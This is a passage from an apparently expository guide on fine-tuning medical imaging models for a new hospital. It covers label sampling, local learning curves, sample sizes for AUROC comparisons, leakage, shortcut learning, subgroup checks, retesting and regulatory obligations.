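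A hospital can find more positives by using the source model's scores to choose which cases to label. Tan and Heagerty (2020), in *Predictive case control designs for modification learning*, simulated this by drawing half of each sample from patients above a cut-off score and half from those below. When 10% of patients had the outcome, about 200 labels chosen this way gave the same chance of detecting a need for recalibration as 1,000 random labels. Another simulation tested how well each method found the variables whose effects differed at the new site. When one in five findings was false, 500 labels chosen by score revealed 80% of the real changes, compared with 10% for 500 random labels. The advantage was smaller when 25% of patients had the outcome.

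Adding known positives to a training set distorts a model's probabilities. Choosing patients by the source model's score avoids this in principle, because among patients with the same score, disease is as common in the sample as in the hospital. But Tan and Heagerty tested the method in simulations of logistic regression, not neural networks, and it works only if the source model still ranks patients reasonably well. The San Diego model, for example, often missed pneumonia behind the heart. It would have given such films low scores, so a sample weighted towards high scores would have contained few of them.

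### New tasks and new sites

Developers of foundation models (general models pretrained on very large datasets) often report that a few dozen labeled cases are enough for fine-tuning. Many of these results are for adapting a model to a new task, whereas a hospital that already has a working model usually needs to adapt it to a new site.

The best-known figure is for teaching a model a new task. In *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest X-ray Models using Less Data*, Chen, Nabulsi and colleagues (2022) pretrained networks on 821,544 chest radiographs from India and the United States. A small classifier trained on the networks' features from just 45 films detected tuberculosis with an AUROC of 0.95 on outside films. Predicting severe COVID-19 took 528 films and reached an AUROC of only 0.75. The reported data saving of up to 688-fold is relative to pretraining on non-medical images, not to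 an existing model for either disease. Uddin and Sellergren (2022) report in *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest Radiography Model Development* that small classifiers on frozen features also outperformed fine-tuning the whole network for both diseases.

Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, tried to predict how many labels are needed from a small number of labelled films. They fitted the learning curve AUROC(n) = α − β/n^γ, where n is the number of positive films, to results for 21 findings on films from a Boston hospital. They trained only a final layer on each of four networks, with five negatives per positive, and repeated each run ten times. From results with at most 50 positives, they estimated how many positives would give an AUROC of 0.90. For one network, XraySigLIP, the estimate was 8 for pulmonary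 fibrosis, 120 for hiatal hernia, 2,365 for an enlarged heart and over a million for a broken collarbone.

Nechaev and colleagues conclude that small samples reliably predict the performance plateau, but some of their predictions were badly wrong. For atelectasis, XraySigLIP's curve reached 0.90 at 67 positives, yet the measured AUROC with all available data was 0.81. The fitting procedure also required a plateau of at least 0.80, so it could not predict a lower one. The average error fell quickly until the curves included 50 to 100 positives, which is a useful minimum for a hospital trying the method. These numbers come from new tasks at one hospital.

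*How to Train Your CheXDragon* (Van Uden, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) describes moving networks from Stanford chest films to new tasks on films from Utah and New Zealand. A network trained on Stanford's labels averaged an AUROC of 0.870 after fine-tuning on 1% of the new labels, 0.919 on 10% and 0.937 on all of them. Going from 10% to all of the labels added about 31,000 films and raised the AUROC by 0.018. A network pretrained on everyday photographs reached only 0.908 with all the labels. In New Zealand, 1% meant about 154 films, with about 26 cases of pneumothorax but only two or three rib fractures. Every network received a new final layer, so the study doesn't show how the original networks performed at the new sites without fine-tuning.

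*Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* includes results for models without fine-tuning on the new data. The table compares models built with its pretraining method, REMEDIS, before and after fine-tuning on all the new training data. The collection sizes include validation and test cases.

| Task and move | Size of new collection | As is | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, US to Australia | 28,300 cases | 0.763 | 0.864 |
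| Diabetic eye disease, Thailand to Australia | 3,779 photographs | 0.731 | 0.816 |
| Chest films, Stanford to NIH | 47,699 films | 0.798 | 0.835 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes, breast to bowel cancer | 5,161 cases | 0.876 | 0.958 |
| Bowel cancer survival, later patients | 671 cases | 0.712 | 0.798 |
| Mammography, UK to US | 41,043 cases | 0.725 | 0.750 |

The first row shows how often the correct condition was among the model's top three answers, and the other rows show AUROC. The survival row covers a later period at the same institution, while in the lymph-node row both the hospital and the type of cancer differ. In mammography, fine-tuning on a very large local dataset raised AUROC by only 0.025.

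The starting model also affected how many labels the new site needed. On the NIH films, REMEDIS reached the lower end of clinicians' performance with 1,179 local films. A model pretrained on a large set of everyday photographs needed 2,630, and one pretrained on a smaller set needed 11,959.

Fewer cases can be enough when each label is an outline. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026) reports that 20 local annotations raised average overlap from 0.483 to 0.774 across ten transfers. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (Qin, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that five labelled examples can help its model adapt to a new setting. The largest relative gains were on cervical scans from China, where the unadapted model had done worst.

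Adjusting fewer parameters also requires data from fewer people. *Transferable conditional brain charts link cortico-subcortical structure to Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) presents models that compare a person's brain measurements with the normal range. Adapting the models to a new site with data from about 20 healthy people gave half to three-quarters of the improvement achieved with 100. With up to about 30 people, adjusting only the average worked better than refitting four parameters, which was unstable with five people. With about 50 or more, refitting the four parameters worked at least as well.

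### When training from scratch catches up

With enough local data, starting from weights trained elsewhere may add little. In *GreenRFM* (2026), a network for abdominal CT scans had an AUROC of 0.705 at a new hospital. Training a new final layer on local scans raised it to 0.768, and fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 0.821. A network trained from scratch on the hospital's scans reached 0.804, so most of the gain was possible without those weights.

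*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) varied the amount of local data at each of three institutions. With little local data, a model trained at the other two institutions usually beat the local one. With more, the local model approached or overtook the outside model, but the amount needed depended on the institution and the performance measure. Johnson and colleagues' local model for predicting deaths in intensive care had still not caught up when trained on 2,400 patients.

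A network trained from scratch that overtakes an adapted foundation model on local test cases may still do worse at other hospitals. Kutlusan and Li found that networks trained from scratch remained competitive on images from the training source when data were plentiful, and drew boundaries more precisely. The adapted foundation model did better on images from every outside institution.

The same number of cases can also bring different gains at different sites. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) predicted dementia at ten research centres using data from 0 to 100 local patients. With 100 patients, prediction error fell by 16% at one centre and 6% at another. At three centres the method did no better than the standard method, and at a fourth it did worse whenever it used local data. The paper suggests that a centre gains most when a source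 centre closely resembles it, but the results only partly support this, because the centre with the closest match was among the three that saw little benefit.

### The studies side by side

Starting performance is AUROC unless the table gives another measure. Semicolons separate results for different models, sites or outcomes.

| Task and place | Study | Local cases for fine-tuning | Source model as is | Change after fine-tuning |
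|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal head size, US | Gao and colleagues | 2; 16 images | 17.06 mm error | 1.32 mm worse; 1.37 mm better (neither significant) |
| Outlining tasks, ten transfers | *MedAdaptAgent* | 20 images or scans | 0.483 overlap | +0.291 |
| White blood cells, eight collections | Chossegros and colleagues | 0–100 images each | 0.59 accuracy | +0.30 |
| Breathing tubes in adults, 23 hospitals | Chen and colleagues | About 50 films each | 16.39 mm error | 3.90 mm better |
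| Breathing tubes in newborns, 30 units | Reported by Yesil | 50 films each | 4.30 cm error | 3.01 cm better |
| Mammography, Finland | Africano and colleagues | Fewer than 382 women | 0.56; 0.72 | +0.05; −0.03 (neither significant) |
| COVID-19, Vietnam | Yang, Dung and colleagues | 364; 322 patients | 0.562; 0.489 | +0.145; +0.161 |
| Children's pneumonia, Bangladesh | Nazim-E-Alam | 326 films | 0.798 | No gain |
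| Lung nodules, China | Cai and colleagues | 440 nodules | 0.812; 0.668 | +0.039; +0.056 |
| Breast density, US | Matthews and colleagues | 500 images | Kappa 0.71; 0.72 | +0.01; +0.07 |
| Pneumonia, San Diego | Hurt and colleagues | About 1,170 films | 0.756 | +0.085 |
| Mammography, four models in Australia | Jiang and colleagues | Under 1,284 women, half with cancer | 0.784–0.824 | +0.040 to +0.060 |
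| COVID-19, England | Yang, Soltan and Clifton | 350–11,400 patients, 40–590 with COVID-19 | 0.860–0.915 | +0.007 to +0.020 |
| Mammography, South Australia | Condon and colleagues | About 4,480 women, 2,000 with cancer | 0.76; 0.84 | +0.06; +0.02 |
| Chest films, Canada | *Machine Learning Model for Chest Radiographs* | 4,510 examinations | Varied by finding | Significant for 6 of 14 findings |
| Intensive care; ventilation; long stay; death, Chicago | Burkhart and colleagues | 6,997 stays | 0.615; 0.675; 0.750; 0.914 | +0.151; +0.133; −0.023; −0.022 |
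| Mammography, Oulu | Isosalo and colleagues | 8,829 examinations, 362 with cancer | Close to the fine-tuned 0.82–0.85 | Slight gain |
| Axillary lymph nodes, Sweden | Jarkman and colleagues | 30 axillary slides, plus sentinel slides | 0.898 | +0.102, on 17 test slides |
| Abdominal CT, new hospital | *GreenRFM* | The hospital's own training scans | 0.705 | +0.116 |

The number of local cases is a poor predictor of how much a model improves. All four AUROC gains above 0.13 were in models that started below 0.70, and these models used between 322 and 6,997 local cases. At Portsmouth, data from 11,400 patients raised AUROC by only 0.020 because the imported models already worked well. The rows also differ in their labels, fine-tuning methods and test sets, so a hospital can't combine them into one curve to estimate how many cases it needs.

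### Drawing a local curve

A hospital can plot its own learning curve from a first batch of labeled cases. It first sets aside test patients, then recalibrates the source model and measures its performance on those patients. This result, plotted as a horizontal line, is the baseline that fine-tuning has to improve on.

The team draws training sets of doubling size from the remaining patients, for example with 10, 20, 40 and 80 positive cases, and keeps the ratio of negatives to positives the same. It draws at least five random sets at each size and keeps all of a patient's images together. The fine-tuning method should stay the same throughout, and any cases used to decide when to stop training count towards the total. The pool should hold well over 80 positives. Otherwise the largest sets will contain nearly the same patients, as they did with 27 images in the fetal study, and their results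 will look misleadingly consistent.

The team then plots the average and the spread at each size. Suppose the recalibrated source model scores 0.825 and the fine-tuned models average:

| Positives | Average AUROC | Gain from last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.773 | – |
| 20 | 0.800 | 0.027 |
| 40 | 0.820 | 0.020 |
| 80 | 0.835 | 0.015 |

On average, fine-tuning starts to improve on the original model somewhere between 40 and 80 positive cases. If some of the five models fine-tuned on 80 positive cases still score below the original model's 0.825, then 80 cases are too few for fine-tuning to help reliably at that hospital.

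Under a power law, each doubling adds a fixed fraction of the previous doubling's gain, here about three-quarters. The next doubling should therefore add about 0.011, and all future doublings together about 0.015 × 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 0.045, for a plateau of 0.88. This plateau estimate is very sensitive to the average at 80 positives. If that average were 0.830 instead of 0.835, the fraction would be one half and the plateau 0.84. If it were 0.840, the gains would not be shrinking and the formula would give no plateau.

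Predicting only one doubling ahead is therefore safer, after checking that results from the smaller training sets would have predicted the result from the largest. The hospital can then weigh the predicted gain against the labelling work. If 5% of patients have the disease, finding 80 more positives means labelling about 1,600 more random cases, for an expected gain of 0.011. Choosing cases by score or searching old reports would reduce the number of cases to label. Comparing the fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch on the largest set, and again after each new batch, shows whether the source weights are still helping.

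## Testing whether the fine-tuned model is better

To draw a learning curve, a hospital compares dozens of models on the same held-out patients and uses the results to make decisions. Comparing the chosen fine-tuned model with the source model on those patients would therefore give a biased result. The hospital needs new patients for this final test, and it should write down the rules of the test before seeing any of its results.

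The test is meant to keep a hospital from replacing the source model with a fine-tuned model that performs worse on unseen local cases. Fine-tuning can make a model worse, as it did when the fetal ultrasound model was fine-tuned on two images, and a small test can miss the decline or even show an improvement.

### Setting the rules in advance

The test cases should be consecutive local patients, as in the first check of the source model, but seen after the last training case. Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare*, argue for new data from the model's target population because results from elsewhere are hard to interpret. They cite a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will restart after a cardiac arrest. In Germany, 43.8% of hearts restarted. The score was well calibrated in a European study where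 the rate was 28%, but poorly calibrated for some patients in two studies where it was 44% and 50%. Testing on a population that looks similar can therefore still give a misleading result.

The team should run both models on every test patient, after resetting the source model's threshold and recalibrating its probabilities. It should set each model's threshold beforehand on tuning cases, aiming for the same sensitivity with both. For each model, *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) chose the highest threshold that gave at least 85% sensitivity on validation photographs, then applied it unchanged to two test collections. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) instead applied the baseline model's threshold to every model. Sharing a threshold is risky after fine-tuning, which can shift all the scores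 without changing how they rank patients.

The hospital also has to decide how large a gain would justify switching to the fine-tuned model, which is easier to judge in numbers of patients than in AUROC. If it sees 10,000 patients a year and 5% have the disease, raising sensitivity from 80% to 84% would find 20 more of the 500 ill patients. If specificity also fell by one percentage point, 95 more healthy patients would get a false alarm. Doctors can say whether they would accept that trade-off.

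A hospital might reasonably replace the source model with the fine-tuned one only if the fine-tuned model's AUROC is at least 0.03 higher, the 95% confidence interval for the gain excludes zero, and sensitivity at the threshold has not dropped. A stricter hospital could require the whole interval to lie above 0.03, but it would need a much larger test.

### How many test patients it takes

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, A, measured on n₊ ill and n₋ healthy patients:

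SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ × n₋)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random ill patients both score higher than one random healthy patient, and Q₂ is the probability that one random ill patient scores higher than two random healthy ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

Take a test set of 800 patients, 50 of them ill, and an AUROC of 0.80. Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, so

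SE = √[(0.16 + 1.31 + 53.26) / 37,500] = 0.038

Nearly all of this standard error comes from the small number of ill patients. With 150 healthy patients instead of 750, it would rise only to 0.040.

If the hospital tested the two models on separate groups of 800 patients, the standard error of the difference in AUROC would be 0.054. Testing both on the same patients, as the Canadian team did, is far more precise. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gives the correction for pairing. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.038 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.024. A measured gain of 0.03 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.017 to 0.077, so it could be due to chance.

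Larger test sets at the same ratio of ill to healthy patients, with the same correlation, give:

| Ill / healthy patients | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gain | True gain the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 750 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.068 |
| 100 / 1,500 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| 200 / 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| 400 / 6,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

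The last column is the one to plan with, because a true gain equal to the smallest significant one would go undetected about half the time. The hospital needs about 255 ill patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.03. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated similar requirements for equal numbers of ill and healthy patients in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*. Detecting a rise from 0.80 to 0.82 takes 909 patients in each group if the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.8, and 2,807 if it is 0.3. Detecting a rise from 0.80 to 0.84 takes 225 in each group at a correlation of 0.8.

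A lightly fine-tuned model can usually be tested on fewer patients, because it agrees more closely with the source model. At a correlation of 0.95 between the two, 50 ill patients give the same precision as 200 do at 0.8.

Once the hospital has both models' scores, it can use a paired bootstrap instead of guessing the correlation. It draws 800 patients at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the two AUROCs. After it repeats this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. This interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients were in the test set. If the hospital retrains the model, even on the same cases, the new model needs its own test.

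Each draw must select a patient, with all their images, rather than a single image. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) shuffled the recorded race of chest radiograph patients so that any difference between groups was due to chance, then tested for differences. A correct test should find one about 5% of the time. Tests that drew patients found a difference in false alarm rates 5% of the time, but tests that treated each image as independent did so 52% of the time.

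### Results at the operating threshold

A comparison of two models' sensitivity depends only on the ill patients whom they classify differently. Suppose the source model finds 40 of 50 ill patients and the fine-tuned model finds 44, having gained six and lost two. If the models were equally good, each of these eight changes would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. Even four gains and no losses would not be statistically significant. With 50 ill patients, the smallest improvement that is significant at the 5% level is six gains and no losses, which raises sensitivity by 12 percentage points.

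The threshold results are therefore more useful for finding new errors than for proving a benefit. A radiologist can review every case that the source model detected and the fine-tuned model missed. Two newly missed large pneumothoraces might matter more than six newly detected faint ones.

### What happens when the test is too small

The October 2026 study *MedAdaptAgent* measured how often a worse model passes a small test. The researchers built software that takes a finished model and some local cases, then uses a language model to choose which adaptations to try. The software applies fixed rules to decide whether an adapted version should replace the original.

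With 20 labelled images, the average overlap score for models that outline organs or tumours rose from 0.483 to 0.774 across ten transfers. The gain came from eight of them, because the software kept the source model for the other two. Three models that had scored below 0.10 account for 63% of the gain. Several transfers were between types of scan, such as CT to MRI, which is a bigger change than moving to another hospital. The researchers assigned images to the adaptation and test sets one by one, so slices from the same patient could be in both, which may have inflated the 0.774. In a separate experiment on outlining the spleen, they kept all slices from a scan in the same set, and 20 labelled MRI scans raised a CT model's score from zero to only 0.230. The tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the larger gain came from having the same patients in both sets.

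For diagnostic models, average AUROC rose from 0.810 to 0.837 across 13 transfers, with 12 labelled cases per transfer (18 for one). Two transfers gained 0.208 and 0.145. The other eleven showed no change on average, and three of them got worse. Retraining only the final layer every time, with no check on the result, gave a higher average of 0.846 but made six models worse. Retraining all the weights made ten models worse and lowered the average to 0.712.

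The researchers then compared two ways of choosing a model, using the same candidates and labels. They drew the labelled cases four times for each of the 13 transfers, which gave 52 decisions. Choosing the model with the highest AUROC on the labelled cases led to 13 harmful replacements. Requiring evidence of improvement over the source model cut this to nine, a 30.8% reduction, and reduced the worst loss from 0.343 to 0.184. The difference is only four decisions, so the true size of the reduction is very uncertain. The stricter rule still picked a worse model about one time in six.

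A dozen labels are too few to show reliably whether the fine-tuned model is better. With six ill and six healthy patients, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.13 for an AUROC of 0.80. In one draw, an adapted chest radiograph model looked better than the source model on the labelled films, but it scored 0.617 on the test films and the source model scored 0.788.

The software's check was also based on the average probability the model gave to the correct answer, not on AUROC. Fine-tuning can raise this average even when the model gets worse at ranking ill patients above healthy ones. Suppose two ill patients each score 0.60 and a healthy one scores 0.50, and fine-tuning changes the ill patients' scores to 0.95 and 0.45 and the healthy one's to 0.46. The average probability of the correct answer rises from 0.57 to 0.65, but AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

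Strict rules can also reject better models. For one spleen model, the software rejected an adapted version because its gain on two selection scans was 0.028 and the rule required 0.05. That version did much better than the source model on the test scans.

### The same patients in training and testing

When some test patients are also in the training set, only the fine-tuned model benefits, because the source model was not trained on any local patients. The overlap therefore adds that whole advantage to the measured gain from fine-tuning.

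Measured accuracy can be much too high when slices from the same person's scan appear in both the training and test sets. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease from single slices of brain scans of 200 people. When they put all of each person's slices in either the training set or the test set, the networks classified 66% to 69% of test slices correctly. When they split the slices at random, accuracy rose to between 94% and 99%. They then gave each person a random label, so that there was nothing about the disease to learn. Accuracy was about 50% with people kept apart and about 95% with slices split at random, because the networks could match a test slice to other slices of the same brain and repeat the label.

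Leakage is harder to notice when the score without it is already high. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, fine-tuned four general pretrained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 slices from 233 patients. Balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across the three types, was 0.92 to 0.95 when they split the slices by patient. It was 0.03 to 0.05 higher when they split them by image, which is enough to pass many acceptance tests. Calibration also looked better, with one network's error falling from 0.032 to 0.003. The collection contained no exact duplicates, so searching for them would not have revealed the leakage.

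A hospital should suspect leakage if a few training cases produce a large gain, or if the gain disappears in patients who first came to the hospital after training ended. It should also be wary of published gains when the researchers don't report how they split their data. In *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental AI, researchers confirmed in only four of 16 publications that they had split the data by patient.

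### Choosing the best of many versions

Suppose a team fine-tunes ten versions of a model, none of them truly better than the source model, and compares them on the 800 test patients. If every pair of AUROC estimates has a correlation of 0.8, the best of the ten will appear to beat the source model by 0.026 on average. With 100 versions, the average false gain would be 0.043. In both cases, the gain would shrink towards zero on new patients.

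The team should therefore choose one version on the validation set and run the final test only on that version. If it wants to test several, it needs stronger evidence for each. The Holm procedure does this by ordering the P values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the smallest has to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. The diabetic retinopathy study included 36 comparisons on each collection, so the smallest P value had to be below 0.0014.

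### Labels that reward imitation

If the test labels come from routine reports, as in the Canadian chest radiograph study, a fine-tuned model can score higher by learning what local radiologists tend to leave out. For example, if 100 patients have fluid around the lung and the reports omit it in 20, perhaps because ward staff already knew, a model that also omits it in those 20 will score higher than one that correctly reports it in all 100.

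| Model | Found among 80 reported | Found among 20 unreported | Sensitivity against reports | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 72 | 18 | 90% | 90% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76 | 2 | 95% | 78% |

Fine-tuning has taught the model to miss 12 more patients. It still looks better than the source model on both measures when scored against the reports, because the source model correctly flagged 18 patients whose reports omit the finding, and these count as false alarms.

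To catch this, the hospital needs experts to read films without seeing the report or the models' answers. To compare the models, the experts need to read only the films that the two classify differently, because on the rest both models are right or both are wrong. If the models disagree on 60 of 800 films, reading those 60 shows how many more ill patients one model finds and how many more false alarms it raises.

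### Balanced samples and local shortcuts

Researchers often test on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients to reduce labelling. This doesn't bias sensitivity, specificity or AUROC if patients are chosen at random within each group, but it can distort accuracy and favour the model that would be less accurate in the clinic. If the source model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the fine-tuned model has 90% and 84%, the fine-tuned model is more accurate on a balanced sample, at 87% compared with 85%. In a clinic where 5% of patients are ill, its accuracy is 84%, compared with 90% for the source model. For every 1,000 patients, it finds five more who are ill and raises 57 more false alarms. The hospital may still prefer the fine-tuned model, but accuracy on the balanced sample doesn't show the extra false alarms.

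Shortcuts are harder to detect because a model that uses them can still do well on a clean test with new local patients. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, fine-tuning can teach the model to give higher scores to images from that machine. The shortcut also works on the test patients, because they were X-rayed on the same machines, but it fails when the hospital moves the machine or buys another.

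*Does the Quantum Layer Help?* describes a possible case of this failure. In a popular collection of brain MRI images, the training images of gliomas, a type of tumour, came from one source and nearly all the tumour-free images came from another, so a model could separate the two partly by source. Fine-tuned models often misclassified gliomas from a different source as another kind of tumour or as no tumour, though those gliomas may also have looked different.

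The hospital can check whether the model is using a shortcut by calculating AUROC separately for each machine and department. If fine-tuning has improved disease detection, AUROC should rise within most of them. A gain that appears only when all patients are pooled probably comes from the model recognising where the image was taken, as with the 2018 pneumonia models.

### Small groups of patients

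A fine-tuned model can improve overall but get worse in one group. Suppose a fifth of the 800 test patients belong to a minority group, 10 of them ill and 150 healthy. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between the models is 0.054 in that group, so the model's AUROC there could fall by 0.10 without the change being significant. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the standard error of a single AUROC is at most about 1/(2√N), where N is the number of ill or healthy patients, whichever is smaller. This limit is 0.079 when N is 40 and 0.041 when N is 150.

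A hospital should check error rates in each patient group as well as AUROC. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest radiograph models at two American hospitals, using one threshold per model for all patients. They found no significant difference in AUROC between racial groups for any model at either hospital, but false alarm rates differed significantly for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy films at the first hospital and 6 at the second. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings, so the shared threshold was effectively stricter for them.

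These results don't show that the models ranked patients equally well in all groups. At the first hospital, the typical difference in AUROC was 0.060, but the test could reliably detect only differences above about 0.082. The models were also simple classifiers trained on frozen features, not fine-tuned clinical models. Still, a hospital that finds more errors in one group after fine-tuning should check whether the threshold is causing them before it retrains the model.

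For the smallest patient groups, no test of practical size can prove that the model is safe. The hospital can add more patients from those groups to the test set, report their results separately, and agree in advance on how large a drop in performance would stop it from adopting the model, even if the drop isn't statistically significant.

### Testing again after a change

Passing a test shows that a model works with the scanners, patients and working practices in place at the time. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes "recurring local validation", in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and repeats the test at intervals. The paper cites Epic's sepsis model as an example. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would fit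 the next version to each hospital's patients.

Youssef and colleagues suggest starting in silent mode, where the model scores real patients but doctors don't see the results. This also keeps the model from influencing the labels used to test it. Once doctors can see its output, they may start to echo it in their reports, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is. Youssef and colleagues offer no data on how often a hospital should repeat the test, so it is better to retest after specific events than on a fixed schedule. These events include a new scanner, an update to image-processing software, a new laboratory method, and changes in how staff record diagnoses or which patients the clinic admits.

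Monitoring the alert rate between tests takes little work and can give early warning of a problem. If a model normally flags 15% of 800 patients a month, the number of alerts will usually vary between 100 and 140 by chance alone. A month with 170 alerts is a reason to check the inputs and label a new sample.

The hospital should keep the source model running silently alongside the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning can erase some of what a model learned earlier, so the source model could become the better choice again when a new scanner arrives. Each retest also needs new patients.

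### Altering a regulated product

Changing the weights of a licensed product also has legal consequences. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the change follows a plan that the FDA has already authorised. The plan can allow for adjustments at individual hospitals, but it covers only the manufacturer's changes. A hospital that significantly alters a product's performance itself may count as a remanufacturer, with its own legal duties. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a marketed device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The regulation sets lighter requirements for devices that hospitals make or modify for their own use, but the hospital needs a quality management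 system and must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. For many hospitals, the simplest arrangement is for the manufacturer to fine-tune the model and take responsibility for the new version, while the hospital withholds the test patients' data from the manufacturer and decides whether the model passes.
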